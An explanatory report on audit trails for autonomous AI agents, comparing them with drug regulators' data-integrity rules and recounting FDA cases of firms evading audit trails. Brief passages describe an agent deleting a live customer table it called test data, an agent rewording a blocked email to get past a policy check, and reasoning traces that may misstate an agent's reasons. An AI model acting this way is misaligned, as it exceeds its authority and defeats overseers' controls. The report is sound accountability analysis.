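# What a trustworthy audit trail for autonomous AI agents would require

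## What must an audit trail let an outsider establish?

An audit trail is a secure, time-stamped record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and under what authority. Accountants, hospitals and drug makers have kept such records for decades. AI developers now face the same demand because of agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. An agent can run commands on a computer, change a database, send email and spend money. When one of these actions does harm, somebody has to work out what happened and who is responsible. Investigators usually have little to go on except stored files, such as a list of commands, a note of who approved what, and the text the model wrote as it worked. How useful those files are depends on what the investigator needs to prove with them, and to whom.

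### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working and chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent processing receipts from a business trip, with no sequence of steps written in advance. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and then try again.

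An AI agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It begins with a prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. The model then generates text that is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

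Codex resends the accumulated conversation with every request because the model keeps no memory between requests. At any given moment, the model can draw only on its training and the text Codex sent. That text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long job fills it, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. An investigator who wants to know what text the model had received at step 300 therefore needs the shortened version as well as the original.

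Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain-of-thought, may not give the true reasons for an action, though it is tempting to treat it as evidence of them. Messages, reasoning, tool calls and results together make up the transcript of a session.

An agent commonly involves two companies. The provider supplies the model, the operator runs an agent built on it, and either may have written the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, treats the harness as something to govern separately from the files and databases the agent acts on and from the commercial channel that delivers it. One reason it gives is that whether anyone can later reconstruct an agent's behaviour depends on whether the harness keeps a record of the run, however good the model is.

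### An invented incident

In this invented case, an operator runs an agent on a provider's model, and an employee tells the agent to clear test data. At 02:13 a person clicks "approve" on a request from the agent. At 02:14 the agent deletes a live customer table. The database log shows the deletion under a service account (a login meant for software) that several programs and staff members share. In its visible reasoning, the agent calls the table "test".

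The operator blames the provider because the provider's model mistook live data for test data. The provider blames the operator because the operator gave the agent the power to delete live data and had a person there who could have stopped it. Both can point to entries in a log, but those entries don't establish who is at fault.

### Logs and audit trails

A log is any stored list of events. Engineers keep logs to find faults, and they read them with colleagues who share that goal. If a useful detail is missing, an engineer can add it to the logging code and wait for the fault to recur. The readers of an audit trail are outsiders, such as a customer whose data is missing, an insurer, a regulator, or a court. They did not witness the events, cannot reproduce them, and have reason to doubt whoever supplies the trail.

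*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes audit as "evidence production designed for the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder". Tallam adds that a compliance label does not turn a log into such evidence. Tallam works for a software vendor and so has a commercial interest in this distinction, but drug regulators, who have no such interest, define an audit trail similarly.

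The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) is guidance on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the US legal minimum for making drugs. It defines an audit trail as a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record" that must allow someone to reconstruct the events "relating to the creation, modification, or deletion of an electronic record". "Computer-generated" means that the system writes the entry in the course of the work, so the record does not depend on a person who may be too busy or embarrassed to write it.

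The FDA's example is a run of high performance liquid chromatography, a laboratory method that separates a sample into its ingredients and plots each one as a peak. Software calculates quantities from the peaks. An analyst can make the peaks smaller or larger by shifting the baseline and reprocessing the same data, sometimes for good reason. The trail should therefore include the user's name, the date and time, the settings the software used to measure the peaks, and the details of any reprocessing. The analyst should also document the reason for reprocessing. An inspector who had only the final figure could not tell whether somebody had reworked the data until the batch passed.

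The same guidance also discusses metadata, the contextual information a reader needs to understand a piece of data. The number 23, for example, is meaningless without its unit, "mg". An agent's log entry that reads "delete: success" is nearly as meaningless without the names of the table and its database.

The FDA's definition concerns the history of electronic records, so it fits a deleted table better than an email or payment made by an agent, where the dispute is often about permission. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) include permission in their definition of an audit trail, which links technical events to owners, approvals and waivers. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

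*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. It also recommends that companies that deploy agents protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. But a list of what to record does not provide a test for whether the record is sufficient.

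### The five-part verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an auditor must be able to conclude, and separates three terms that are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the aim, and means that an auditor can tell whether the system followed its policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however, since a firm may keep excellent evidence that no outsider has the right to see.

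In their account, a defensible audit ends in a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The right-hand column applies each part to the invented incident.

| Part of the verdict | The auditor's question | Evidence for the deleted table |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | The exact command, the table and database it reached, and the result |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | The employee's instruction, any earlier attempts, and the approval step |
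| Compliance (ν) | Did the action comply with a stated policy? | The operator's rule on deletions as it stood that night, and every fact the rule turns on |
| Responsibility (r) | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the shared login back through the agent to a person or company |
| Integrity (σ) | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Protection that would expose any later change to the files |

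Each part can fail while the others hold. For the action, a log may record every database call but omit the query and the data returned. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for each action that appears. If a system scores 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity, an auditor can tell that many actions occurred but not what they were.

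Missing context is harder to notice. In the paper's running example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both steps, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent ran normally or worked around a control.

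The framework's most useful result shows when an auditor cannot determine compliance. Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking a record against such a rule has three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable (⊥). The outcome is undecidable if even one field the rule needs is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. The needed fields can be spread across several entries, but the auditor must find all of them to decide the rule.

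Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it does follow almost directly from their definition of "decidable", but it matters considerably in practice. Suppose the operator's rule was that the agent may delete a live table only after a named person has approved the deletion of that table, but the approval system stored only the word "approved", the user's name and the time 02:13, not what the request was for. Nobody could then determine whether the deletion complied, and log entries about other matters would not help, however many there were. Adding the missing field afterwards would help only with future incidents. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace elsewhere.

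Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict. If the record showed no approval of any kind before the deletion, that would establish that the operator's rule was broken, even without the missing description of the request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to the same framework, handles this better by setting different requirements for the two verdicts. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim such as "a person approves every external email", even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the record captured every such email and that a person approved each one. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

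Zhao also works through a hypothetical case that resembles the click at 02:13. An agent emails an attachment to an outside address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering the email. Because the firm's policy required one, the claim that the email was authorized fails despite the click, provided the server's log is complete. The click establishes only that the interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account. In Zhao's view, no record can show what that person understood, and there is reason to question it, since Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task brings repeated ones.

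The framework has gaps that its authors acknowledge. They have not formally proved that five parts are sufficient, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. The framework also doesn't cover rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. A machine can check a rule like "delete only test data" if every table is labelled, but not if staff simply know which tables hold test data.

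### Why drug making is a useful comparison

Few industries have more experience than drug making with records that a sceptical outsider must rely on, because drugs are hard to check directly. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that a consumer usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a drug is safe or will work. Testing the finished pills helps only to a limited extent because the test destroys them, so a manufacturer may test just 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, a random sample of 100 would contain no defective tablets about nine times in ten.

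Regulators therefore look at how the factory made the batch, and for that they depend on the factory's own records. *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), published by PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of drug inspectorates, states that an inspection's effectiveness depends on the reliability of the evidence the inspector receives, and that the firm under inspection is responsible for that evidence.

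That firm has a financial interest in the answer. Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), adapted from testimony to a US Senate committee, notes that whether to withhold a batch is often a judgement call. Makers of low-margin drugs have strong incentives to release a questionable product and avoid the loss. To counter this, US law penalises breaches in the manufacturing process itself. A drug made in breach of CGMP counts as "adulterated" even if there is nothing wrong with it, and the FDA can go to court without direct evidence of a defect.

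The operator of an agent is in a similar position to the drug maker. In the invented incident, the customers can see that their data is gone but not why. Together, the operator and the provider hold the evidence, and each would benefit more from some versions of it than from others.

The comparison is weakest for the analyst who runs a laboratory test. Ojewale and colleagues define accountability as requiring identifiable actors, some means of questioning them, and the possibility of consequences. An analyst meets all three conditions. The analyst is a named legal person with a salary and a career to lose. Investigators can interview the analyst and compare the answers with the file, and the FDA can bring criminal cases over CGMP violations, seeking fines and jail time.

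Questioning an agent about its actions is of little use. Someone could send the model the transcript the next morning and ask why it deleted the table, but the model has no memory of the night apart from that transcript, so its answer adds no independent evidence. An agent also has no career to lose and cannot go to jail, so any penalty has to fall on the operator, the provider or the person who clicked "approve". Drug rules that work because analysts fear discovery will need a different target when the worker is an agent. Rules that keep the worker from altering the record are more likely to carry over.

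## What do drug regulators require of electronic records?

A computer can replace a number in a record without leaving any sign of the old one, whereas an ink correction on paper leaves the old figure visible under the crossing-out. In 1997 the FDA issued Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets the conditions for accepting electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. British and European regulators have since written their own rules with much the same aim, which is to make changes as easy to spot in an electronic record as in a paper one.

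### Part 11 and its narrowing

The central list of duties is in section 11.10 of the US federal regulations, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*. In a closed system, the people responsible for the records also control who can access them. Most company computers are closed systems, so the firm that gains from a good test result usually also decides who can edit it.

Paragraph (e) requires firms to use audit trails to "independently record" when "operator entries and actions" create, change or delete an electronic record. "Operator" here means the person at the machine, not a company that runs an AI agent. "Independently" again means that the software writes the entry. A change must not obscure earlier information, so if an analyst corrects 98.2 to 99.1, both figures have to stay. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, and the FDA may read and copy it.

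Other paragraphs of section 11.10 set requirements that an audit trail cannot meet alone. Firms must validate their systems by testing that they work as intended and can reveal invalid or altered records. Only authorised people may enter the system, sign a record or alter one. Firms also need written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, so that a signer cannot easily disown a record.

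Paragraph (e) requires the date and time but not the reason for a change, and it does not expressly require a name. The chromatography example in the FDA's 2018 guidance includes both the name and the reason.

In 2003 the FDA issued guidance that narrowed how it applied Part 11, without amending the regulation. It was responding to concerns that a broad reading would restrict the use of electronic technology, cost far more than expected in 1997, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The FDA would now apply Part 11 only to records that its other rules already required, and only if a firm kept them electronically in place of paper or relied on the electronic version for regulated work. It would also generally not enforce several of Part 11's own requirements, including the one for audit trails. Firms were to decide whether they needed an audit trail based on what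 the other rules required and the risk to the product and the record.

The concession was limited, because the ordinary manufacturing rules still applied, and they require laboratories to keep complete data from all tests. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA bases most of its demands on those older rules and cites Part 11 mainly for signatures. The agency explains that its inspectors had increasingly found data integrity violations. It also describes its 2003 position as provisional until it finishes re-examining Part 11, which it still had not done by 2018.

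### ALCOA+

Regulators test individual records against a list known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The FDA's guidance ties each term to existing regulations, so a US firm whose records fail one of the tests is probably violating a regulation. ALCOA+, used in the 2021 PIC/S guidance for inspectors, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote in its 2018 data integrity guidance that its expectations are the same whichever acronym a firm uses.

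| Term | What it requires | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work | A weighing carries the analyst's own user ID and the number of the balance, not "lab user" |
| Legible | People can read and understand it, corrections included | An analyst changes a pH of 6.8 to 6.3 by drawing a line through the old figure, which stays readable |
| Contemporaneous | Someone makes the record at the time of the work | An analyst counts the colonies on a petri dish and writes the number down there and then |
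| Original | The firm keeps the first capture of the data, or a true copy | The laboratory keeps the data file from a spectrometer, not only a picture of the graph |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The entry gives the weight the balance displayed, not the weight the method called for |
| Complete | Nothing needed to reconstruct the work is missing | The file on a batch of tablets holds the failed first test as well as the second one, which passed |
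| Consistent | Entries follow one order and one set of conventions | The clocks on the balance and the chromatography system agree, and the weighing comes before the injection |
| Enduring | The record lasts as long as the firm has to keep it | The laboratory makes a true copy of a heat-sensitive printout before the paper fades |
| Available | Reviewers can find it and open it | An inspector asks for a three-year-old chromatogram, and the laboratory still has software that opens it |

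An inspector can judge some of these from the file alone, since a missing name or an unreadable page is obvious. Accuracy and completeness are harder to judge, because a file with one passing test looks the same whether the analyst ran only that test or threw away two failures first. Regulators therefore also care how a laboratory produces and stores its records. The MHRA expects the systems themselves to provide control, with periodic audits to find where they could fail, and does not expect firms to routinely examine their data forensically.

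### The controls and the abuses they block

ALCOA+ describes a good record but doesn't explain how to get one from an analyst who wants to hide a result. The FDA's 2018 guidance explains how. The guidance is not binding in itself. It uses "should" for recommendations and generally cites a regulation when it uses "must". The law requires firms to keep complete data and trace each change to one person. To meet such requirements, the agency recommends saving data after every injection and giving administrator rights to someone outside the laboratory, but a firm can choose another method if it satisfies the law.

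The FDA wants chromatography data saved to durable storage after each injection and each processing step. A chromatography system injects a set of samples one after another. If the software keeps the results in temporary memory until the set is finished, an analyst can look at the first few peaks and discard everything before a permanent record exists. The FDA also does not accept weights noted on scrap paper and copied into a notebook later, since the analyst could choose which scraps to copy. Software that saves every entry automatically solves only part of this problem, because somebody still has to type the entry. The agency suggests combining automatic saving with a procedure that requires staff to enter data as soon as they generate it.

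An analyst who sees a bad peak forming can stop the run and blame the instrument. Some runs do fail for innocent reasons, so the FDA does not forbid stopping them, but it asks that the audit trail capture every aborted or incomplete injection and that the firm investigate and justify each one.

A laboratory may set aside a failing result if it has a documented, scientifically sound reason, such as a wrongly diluted sample, but it must keep the original. That result and the report justifying the decision go to the quality unit, which decides whether to release the batch. Without this rule, a firm could repeat a test until something passed, which the FDA calls testing into compliance. If a substandard batch has a one-in-five chance of passing a noisy test, an analyst who can run the test five times and keep the best result has about a two-in-three chance of a pass.

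Firms have also disguised this practice as preparation for a test. Before measuring samples, a laboratory checks its instrument by repeatedly injecting a standard preparation, a step called system suitability. If the analyst injects material from the batch being tested, the check shows in advance whether the batch will pass. The FDA says any actual sample used for this check should be a well-characterised standard from a different batch, and the laboratory should follow a written procedure. Reprocessing the data also lets an analyst choose among results, so laboratories must retain every reprocessed result for review, not only the last.

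**Independent administrators.** A system administrator may be able to alter files and settings, and sometimes to switch off the audit trail. The FDA recommends giving that role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. A laboratory manager under pressure to release a batch should not be able to delete its test data. Separating the roles reduces temptation but does not prevent an administrator from colluding with the laboratory. In slides on data rules, the Danish Medicines Agency (2024) says the trail should also automatically record when an administrator changes the audit trail function or switches it off, and when it comes back on.

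The FDA does not accept shared accounts for changing data or reviewing a colleague's work, because each change and review must be attributable to a specific person. If six analysts use one password, the trail can show that "lab" deleted a file but not which of the six did it. Shared accounts are acceptable if they only allow people to view data. The service account that deleted the customer table in the invented incident would fail this test even if the deletion was justified.

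The FDA's guidance describes **numbered sets of blank forms** that a control group issues and then counts back. Without them, an analyst who dislikes a result on a paper worksheet can write a better number on a clean sheet and throw the first away, and nothing on the new sheet would look wrong. If the laboratory received worksheets 101 to 120 and returned nineteen, somebody has to account for the missing one. Staff should also keep spoiled forms with a written reason for replacing them. Bound notebooks with numbered pages work similarly. Most of the other controls protect data that already exists somewhere, whereas counting forms can reveal a missing record even if nobody knows what was written on it. It cannot reveal work that an analyst did without taking a form.

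**A printout cannot replace a reprocessable record.** The FDA distinguishes static records, whose content is fixed, from dynamic ones, which a user can work with. Some pH meters and balances produce a paper printout as their original record, and the laboratory can keep that. An infrared spectrometer produces a data file that an analyst can reprocess. A printout may show only part of the spectrum and leave out the region where a contaminant appears. The firm therefore has to keep the file, or a true copy that preserves its content, meaning, metadata and dynamic form, along with a way to open it. The MHRA also says that data first captured in a dynamic state should remain available in that state.

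This original-record rule also limits the concession in the 2003 guidance, which often let a firm treat its computer as outside Part 11 if it printed its records and relied on the paper. Relying on paper no longer helps with a dynamic laboratory record, because the ordinary manufacturing rules require the original anyway. Those rules also cover records that do not come from laboratory instruments. For example, the FDA may read an email that authorises the release of a batch, because it is a manufacturing record.

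### Annex 11 and its revision

The European counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines, whose current version dates from 2011. It is less strict about audit trails. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, firms should give "consideration" to having one, based on a risk assessment. For older equipment, PIC/S's 2021 guidance, quoted in *How to handle Legacy Systems if no Audit Trail is available*, lets a firm keep a paper record of changes until it can obtain a system with a full audit trail, provided the paper record achieves an equivalent result.

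The July 2025 draft revision is much firmer. Any system in which users can create, change or delete data should automatically log their manual interactions, recording who made each change, what it was and when. If a user alters or deletes data, the system should ask for the reason. The trail should stay switched on, and no user should be able to edit it. ProPharma also lists stricter access rules, including automatic logouts that users cannot disable, regular access reviews, and login records that a reviewer can search. *Annex 11 Draft*, an early analysis of the text, highlights an alarm log that nobody can erase or deactivate.

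The terms "operator entries" in Part 11 and "manual interactions" in the draft both imply a person at a keyboard. Neither phrase clearly covers an agent that changes a record through a software interface, even if the change has the same effect on the data as a person's would.

ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, criticized the draft for dropping the existing requirement to keep an up-to-date inventory of systems. Without the inventory, it argued, there is no clear way to confirm that a firm has validated every system. This is the same problem as with the numbered worksheets, but for computer systems instead of sheets of paper.

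The revision is not yet in force, so European inspectors still apply the 2011 text. An inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) worked with PIC/S to draft it, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the drafters had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to work through in April 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending final texts of all three documents to the European Commission. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three as works in progress.

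### What draft Annex 22 would allow AI to do

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A model that sorts images of vials into "accept" and "reject" could qualify. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may help with less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that their output is suitable.

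Determinism matters for records as well as for quality. An investigator who doubts the recorded output of a static, deterministic model can have it rerun on the same input and compare the results. If a model may answer the same input differently each time, a rerun cannot establish what it originally produced, so the investigator has to rely more on the original record.

Most of the draft's record-keeping provisions concern testing before a model goes into use. The firm should restrict access to test data, keep an audit trail of who opened or changed it, and allow no copies elsewhere. The people who train the model should never have seen the test data. The firm should also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The count guards against a version of testing into compliance, in which developers adjust a model and retest it on the same examples until it passes.

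The draft also calls for some explanation of a model's results. During testing, the system should record which input features contributed to a decision, and someone should review whether those features were relevant. The system should also log a confidence score where applicable, and the firm should consider having the model return "undecided" if the score is very low. After deployment, the firm has to monitor the model's performance and document and evaluate changes to the model or its surroundings.

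If a person makes the final decision with a model's help, the firm may test the model less, but it then has to monitor that person's performance and keep records of the review. A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why a signature on each output may not be enough. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Its developers had trained it on a sterile site, and the company then also used it at a packaging site. None of the words it had learned to treat as serious appeared there, so it rated every problem medium or low. The quality team approved each rating because each looked reasonable, and only a comparison of several months of ratings revealed the error.

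The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), a note of a February meeting with industry. Paris reports that a prominent objection was to banning a category of technology outright. Many respondents wanted rules that depend on how critical the task is, what the model is for, and what controls surround it. At the February meeting, industry associations asked EMA to consider large language models even in critical applications, under a robust risk-based framework, but the regulators took no position.

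Regulators did reconsider the exclusion. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts whether guardrails could reliably prevent or contain fabricated data, and whether they were good enough for auditability and traceability. It also asked whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of the safeguards. As of November, the exclusion remained in the published draft.

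Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban would not resolve the harder problems. Drug makers already manage variable processes, including human work, so variable output alone is no reason to exclude a model. But several of the draft's controls depend on information that buyers of large language models often cannot get. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The probability a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true.

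Drapeau also points out that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. An agent built on a large language model would still fall under the exclusion because the model is generative. If regulators lifted the exclusion, a manufacturer would have to put the agent under change control, which requires knowing when the agent changes. But an outside provider that hosts the model can change the weights or the system prompt on its own schedule. EMA asked its experts how a manufacturer can stay aware of changes and still audit independently if the AI runs on somebody else's cloud.

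## How have drug makers defeated their audit trails?

The FDA's published warning letters, which describe what its inspectors found wrong at a named plant, are the best public record of how firms get around these rules. *Data Governance and Data Integrity Warning Letters 2017* (2018), a count by the drug supply-chain consortium Rx-360, found data-integrity problems in 56 of the 82 letters the agency sent in 2017 to drug makers other than compounding pharmacies and outsourcing facilities. The letters give the FDA's side, with product names and many figures blacked out, and they seldom establish why somebody deleted a file. Because they cover only firms that got caught, they can show how an evasion works but not how common it is or how often it succeeds.

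### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, passed several FDA inspections while its staff were falsifying test results. The inspectors had concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate, according to *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* (McDowall, 2025), a retrospective in a chromatography magazine. After a whistleblower came forward, four inspectors arrived on 2 May 2005 and this time examined the laboratory's chromatography software.

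Analysts at Able routinely retested or reprocessed samples that failed and reported only the result that passed, according to FDA (2005), the list of findings inspectors left with the firm two months later. In a test of how much of the drug dissolved from a tablet, a tablet of the heart drug atenolol released 30.9%, against a minimum of 85%, and Able reported 102.8%. One sample from a powder blend contained 238.5% of the intended amount of a painkiller, and Able reported 103.2%.

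Analysts swapped vials to change results, or adjusted the software's data-processing settings until the result passed. They also changed sample weights. The strength of a sample is the amount of drug the instrument measures relative to the weight the analyst enters, so a lower weight gives a higher strength. In one batch, an analyst kept changing the weight until a strength of 89.9% became 95.9%. If nothing else changed, understating the weight by about 6% would have been enough. For another batch, somebody cut and pasted the headers on the chromatograms (the plots of the peaks) so that a reviewer would see an unbroken sequence of injections.

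The paper records were false, but the electronic files still contained the original failures. McDowall writes that the software's audit trail was active from installation and that nobody could disable it, so the inspectors could follow the changes. Able's quality unit could have done the same at any time, but it released batches without reviewing either the trail or the electronic data. The laboratory's rules also required it to issue numbered notebooks and log them, but the log had large, unexplained gaps in the numbering.

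At the drug maker Able, the supervisors who should have caught chemists' false results took part in the falsification. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, a criminal charge against one of Able's quality control managers, alleges that in 2003 Patel supervised the falsification of atenolol results on another person's instructions, and that in 2004 he told a chemist under him to falsify results for a second drug. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that six former employees described a "secret project", run from the top of the company, to forge data in laboratory notebooks and win FDA approval. Able recalled all 3,184 batches it had on the market.

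### Keeping a test out of the trail

Able's analysts could not turn off their audit trail, but staff elsewhere have worked without one. The FDA's *Green Wave Analytical LLC* (2022) describes staff testing drugs on a liquid chromatography system with no active audit trail. Their privileges let them delete data and change the test settings. An inspector can see that staff could have removed a result, but may have no way to find out whether they did.

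Another firm switched on audit trails for some of its systems the day before the inspectors came. The compliance company Ofni Systems reproduces the finding, without naming the firm, in *audit trail*, its collection of excerpts from FDA letters. When investigators asked for the audit trail data from the firm's chromatography systems, it gave them spreadsheets with highlighting, inconsistent date formats and no timestamps, unlike a direct export from the software. The firm said it could not supply the originals, and the investigators found at least one other requested record shredded in the trash.

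Leaving the audit trail on and working somewhere it doesn't reach is less conspicuous than turning it off. At Hospira's plant in Liscate, Italy, the server that held the raw chromatography data had a folder named "Test", which had no audit trail and where analysts could save and delete injections. Ofni Systems reproduces this passage from the FDA's warning letter, and DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Posts Warning Letter for Hospira Facility in Italy* identifies the company. The FDA's close-out letter, *Hospira Spa* (2017), gives the plant's location and dates the original warning to 31 March 2015.

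The investigator could tell that somebody had deleted files from the folder. New backups had overwritten the old ones. Hospira itself could not establish what kind of injections the files recorded, who had made the injections, or when the files disappeared. People often cite the case as an example of hidden trial runs, and the folder's name suggests that, but no remaining evidence showed whether the files held harmless practice runs or failed tests of real batches.

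The FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter to a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois, shows what can be hidden in such runs. The agency had inspected the firm the previous October. A chromatography system draws samples from vials in numbered positions, and Ava's analysts used certain positions for "trial injections". The firm's written procedure for gas chromatography required a trial injection before each sequence to check that the instrument had settled. It also stated that the trial was for information only and was not part of the raw data.

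Ava's analysts ran these trials with samples of the product. In one case, a sample of a topical solution exceeded its limit. The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the injections from another position and reported the passing result. The notebook had no record of how the failing samples were prepared. In another case, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the analyst reported the better result. Investigators found the trial chromatograms, and the system's activity log contained entries for samples run from a trial position over nearly two years.

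Ava replied that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording the trial injection or telling a supervisor. The FDA was particularly concerned that written procedures included the practice, since this effectively directed staff to break the manufacturing rules. An analyst could follow the gas chromatography instructions exactly and still leave a failed test out of the batch record.

The same inspection found a gap in the audit trail of another instrument, an infrared spectrometer. The trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs on the spectrometer that week. The analyst said the system often crashed. A crash might be an innocent explanation for the gap, but the tests would still be missing from the trail.

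Innocent faults and deliberate interruptions are hard to tell apart. Another letter in the Ofni collection concerns a laboratory whose software displayed many "Project Integrity Failed" messages, meaning that injections were missing from the results. The firm blamed power cuts, unplugged cables and instrument faults. Staff retested the samples straight after each interruption, and the firm identified seven samples from one week whose original results it had lost. An analyst who deliberately unplugged a cable after seeing a bad peak would leave much the same evidence, though the FDA did not accuse anyone of doing so. McDowall lists short or aborted runs and supposed instrument failures among the newer ways to hide unofficial testing, and advises reviewers to check how each fault and its repair were recorded in the instrument's own log.

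### Deleting with a valid login

Some firms recorded tests properly but then let staff delete the records. At Ava, analysts shared one username and password for liquid chromatography and had administrator privileges to change and delete data. Investigators found deleted gas chromatography sequences in the recycle bin, including some from stability tests, which check whether a drug keeps its quality in storage. Ava said that an employee had broken procedure and that a software update had let users bypass the access restrictions.

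In a similar case in the Ofni collection, an employee opened a computer's recycle bin during an inspection. It contained deleted files with names resembling those of drugs the firm had made since 2017. All the quality staff shared one account on that computer.

At the Indian drug maker USV, the audit trail recorded deletions but did not preserve the deleted results. The FDA's *USV Limited* (2017) describes a June 2016 inspection of a plant in Daman, where operators could delete files on two instruments. Investigators found records of at least six deleted tests in the audit trails, and when the firm searched further, it found 25. USV had no procedure to ensure that anyone kept a backup. On a third instrument, used to identify microbes, any user could also delete files from the backup drive.

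The published letter to USV blacks out both the type of test and the thing tested, leaving only the word "sterile" before the gap. It therefore does not confirm that the 25 deleted results were sterility results, as the case is often summarized. RAPS's *FDA warns two drugmakers in China and India*, a report by a society for regulatory professionals, says the two instruments were used to test for sterility. USV responded by restricting its production staff to viewing and printing, which suggests that people in manufacturing, and not only the microbiology laboratory, had been using the instruments.

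Staff with enough privileges can delete the trail as well as the data. The FDA's *Jinan Jinda Pharmaceutical Chemistry Co., Ltd* (2017) reports that an analyst at this Chinese maker of active ingredients deleted audit trails covering more than seven months on a gas chromatography system. The quality control manager and deputy manager had full administrative rights on every computerised system. Three weeks before the inspection, the company had reserved those rights for IT staff in a new procedure, but the managers still had them.

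A contractor for Applied Therapeutics deleted clinical trial data along with its audit trails. The company was testing a drug called govorestat in 47 children with classic galactosemia, a rare disease that disrupts the body's use of carbohydrates, as Fierce Biotech's *Lawsuit accuses Applied Therapeutics of misleading investors before FDA rejection* explains. It used a web-based system, Q-global, to capture some of the assessments of whether the drug worked. According to the FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), a warning letter of 27 November, the contractor deleted data for all 47 children from Q-global, with the associated audit trails, on 27 March 2024, two days after the agency had announced an inspection of one of the trial's clinics. The FDA learned of the deletion because it asked to check the electronic originals.

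Applied Therapeutics said that the contractor had not consulted it, that the company had recovered the data for all but 11 tests from a backup, and that PDFs and paper score reports made before the deletion still existed. The FDA acknowledged this but held that it could not verify the data without the electronic records in Q-global and their audit trails. A score report doesn't show whether somebody changed an answer before printing it. The letter does not find that the company ordered the deletion or that the contractor meant to obstruct the inspection, though the timing looks bad. Losing the trail also makes it harder to rule out tampering before the deletion, which hurts the company if nobody altered the data.

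### Changing the time or the peaks

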